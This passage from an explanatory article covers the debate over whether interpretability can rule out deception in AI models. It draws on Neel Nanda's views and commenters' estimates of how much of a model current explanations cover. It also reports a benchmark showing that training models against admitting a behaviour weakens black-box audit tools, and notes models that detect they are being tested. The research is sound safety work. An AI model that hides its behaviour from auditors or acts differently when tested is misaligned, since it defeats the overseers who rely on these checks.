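Nanda agrees that testing behaviour has serious flaws, but thinks people overlook equally serious ones in interpretability. Models pack many concepts into the same units, and the tools for separating them make errors. It is also hard to show that a model has no mechanism for deception, because researchers may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule one out.

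A commenter on the post suggested running only the part of the model that people understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the other 0.1%, which might contain a mechanism for deception. Any claim would then be about a system people had built from their explanation of the trained network, rather than about the network itself. Another commenter replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation had yet accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models it was meant to explain.

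Companies put far more effort into making a commercial model's answers sound friendly than researchers put into their experimental models. A commercial model's answers may therefore reveal less about it, while its activations remain informative. This possibility supports Amodei's side of the argument, and the benchmark of Sheshadri and colleagues partly tests it. Stronger training against admitting the behaviour made black-box tools less useful, especially on models trained on transcripts, but it did not make white-box tools any better. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

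According to excerpts in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda no longer thinks that interpretability can guarantee that a system is not deceptive, and he doubts that anything else can. He still wants researchers to use it as one of several imperfect safeguards, since it may catch problems that other methods miss. He is less sure how much it could achieve if large numbers of advanced AI systems did the research. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he described himself as a convert to probes, which are simple classifiers that test for a single property in a model's activations.

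In December 2025, Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering models. The team now works on concrete safety problems and measures its progress on tasks with a clear result. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he cited Anthropic's work on models that detect they are being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

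Barez and colleagues also say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the most important failures that behavioural tests address poorly. Nanda nevertheless intends to use the Jacobian lens when auditing Google's Gemini models. In the *External commentary* of July 2026, he predicts that it will be moderately useful, though he would not be surprised if it failed to help in any particular investigation.
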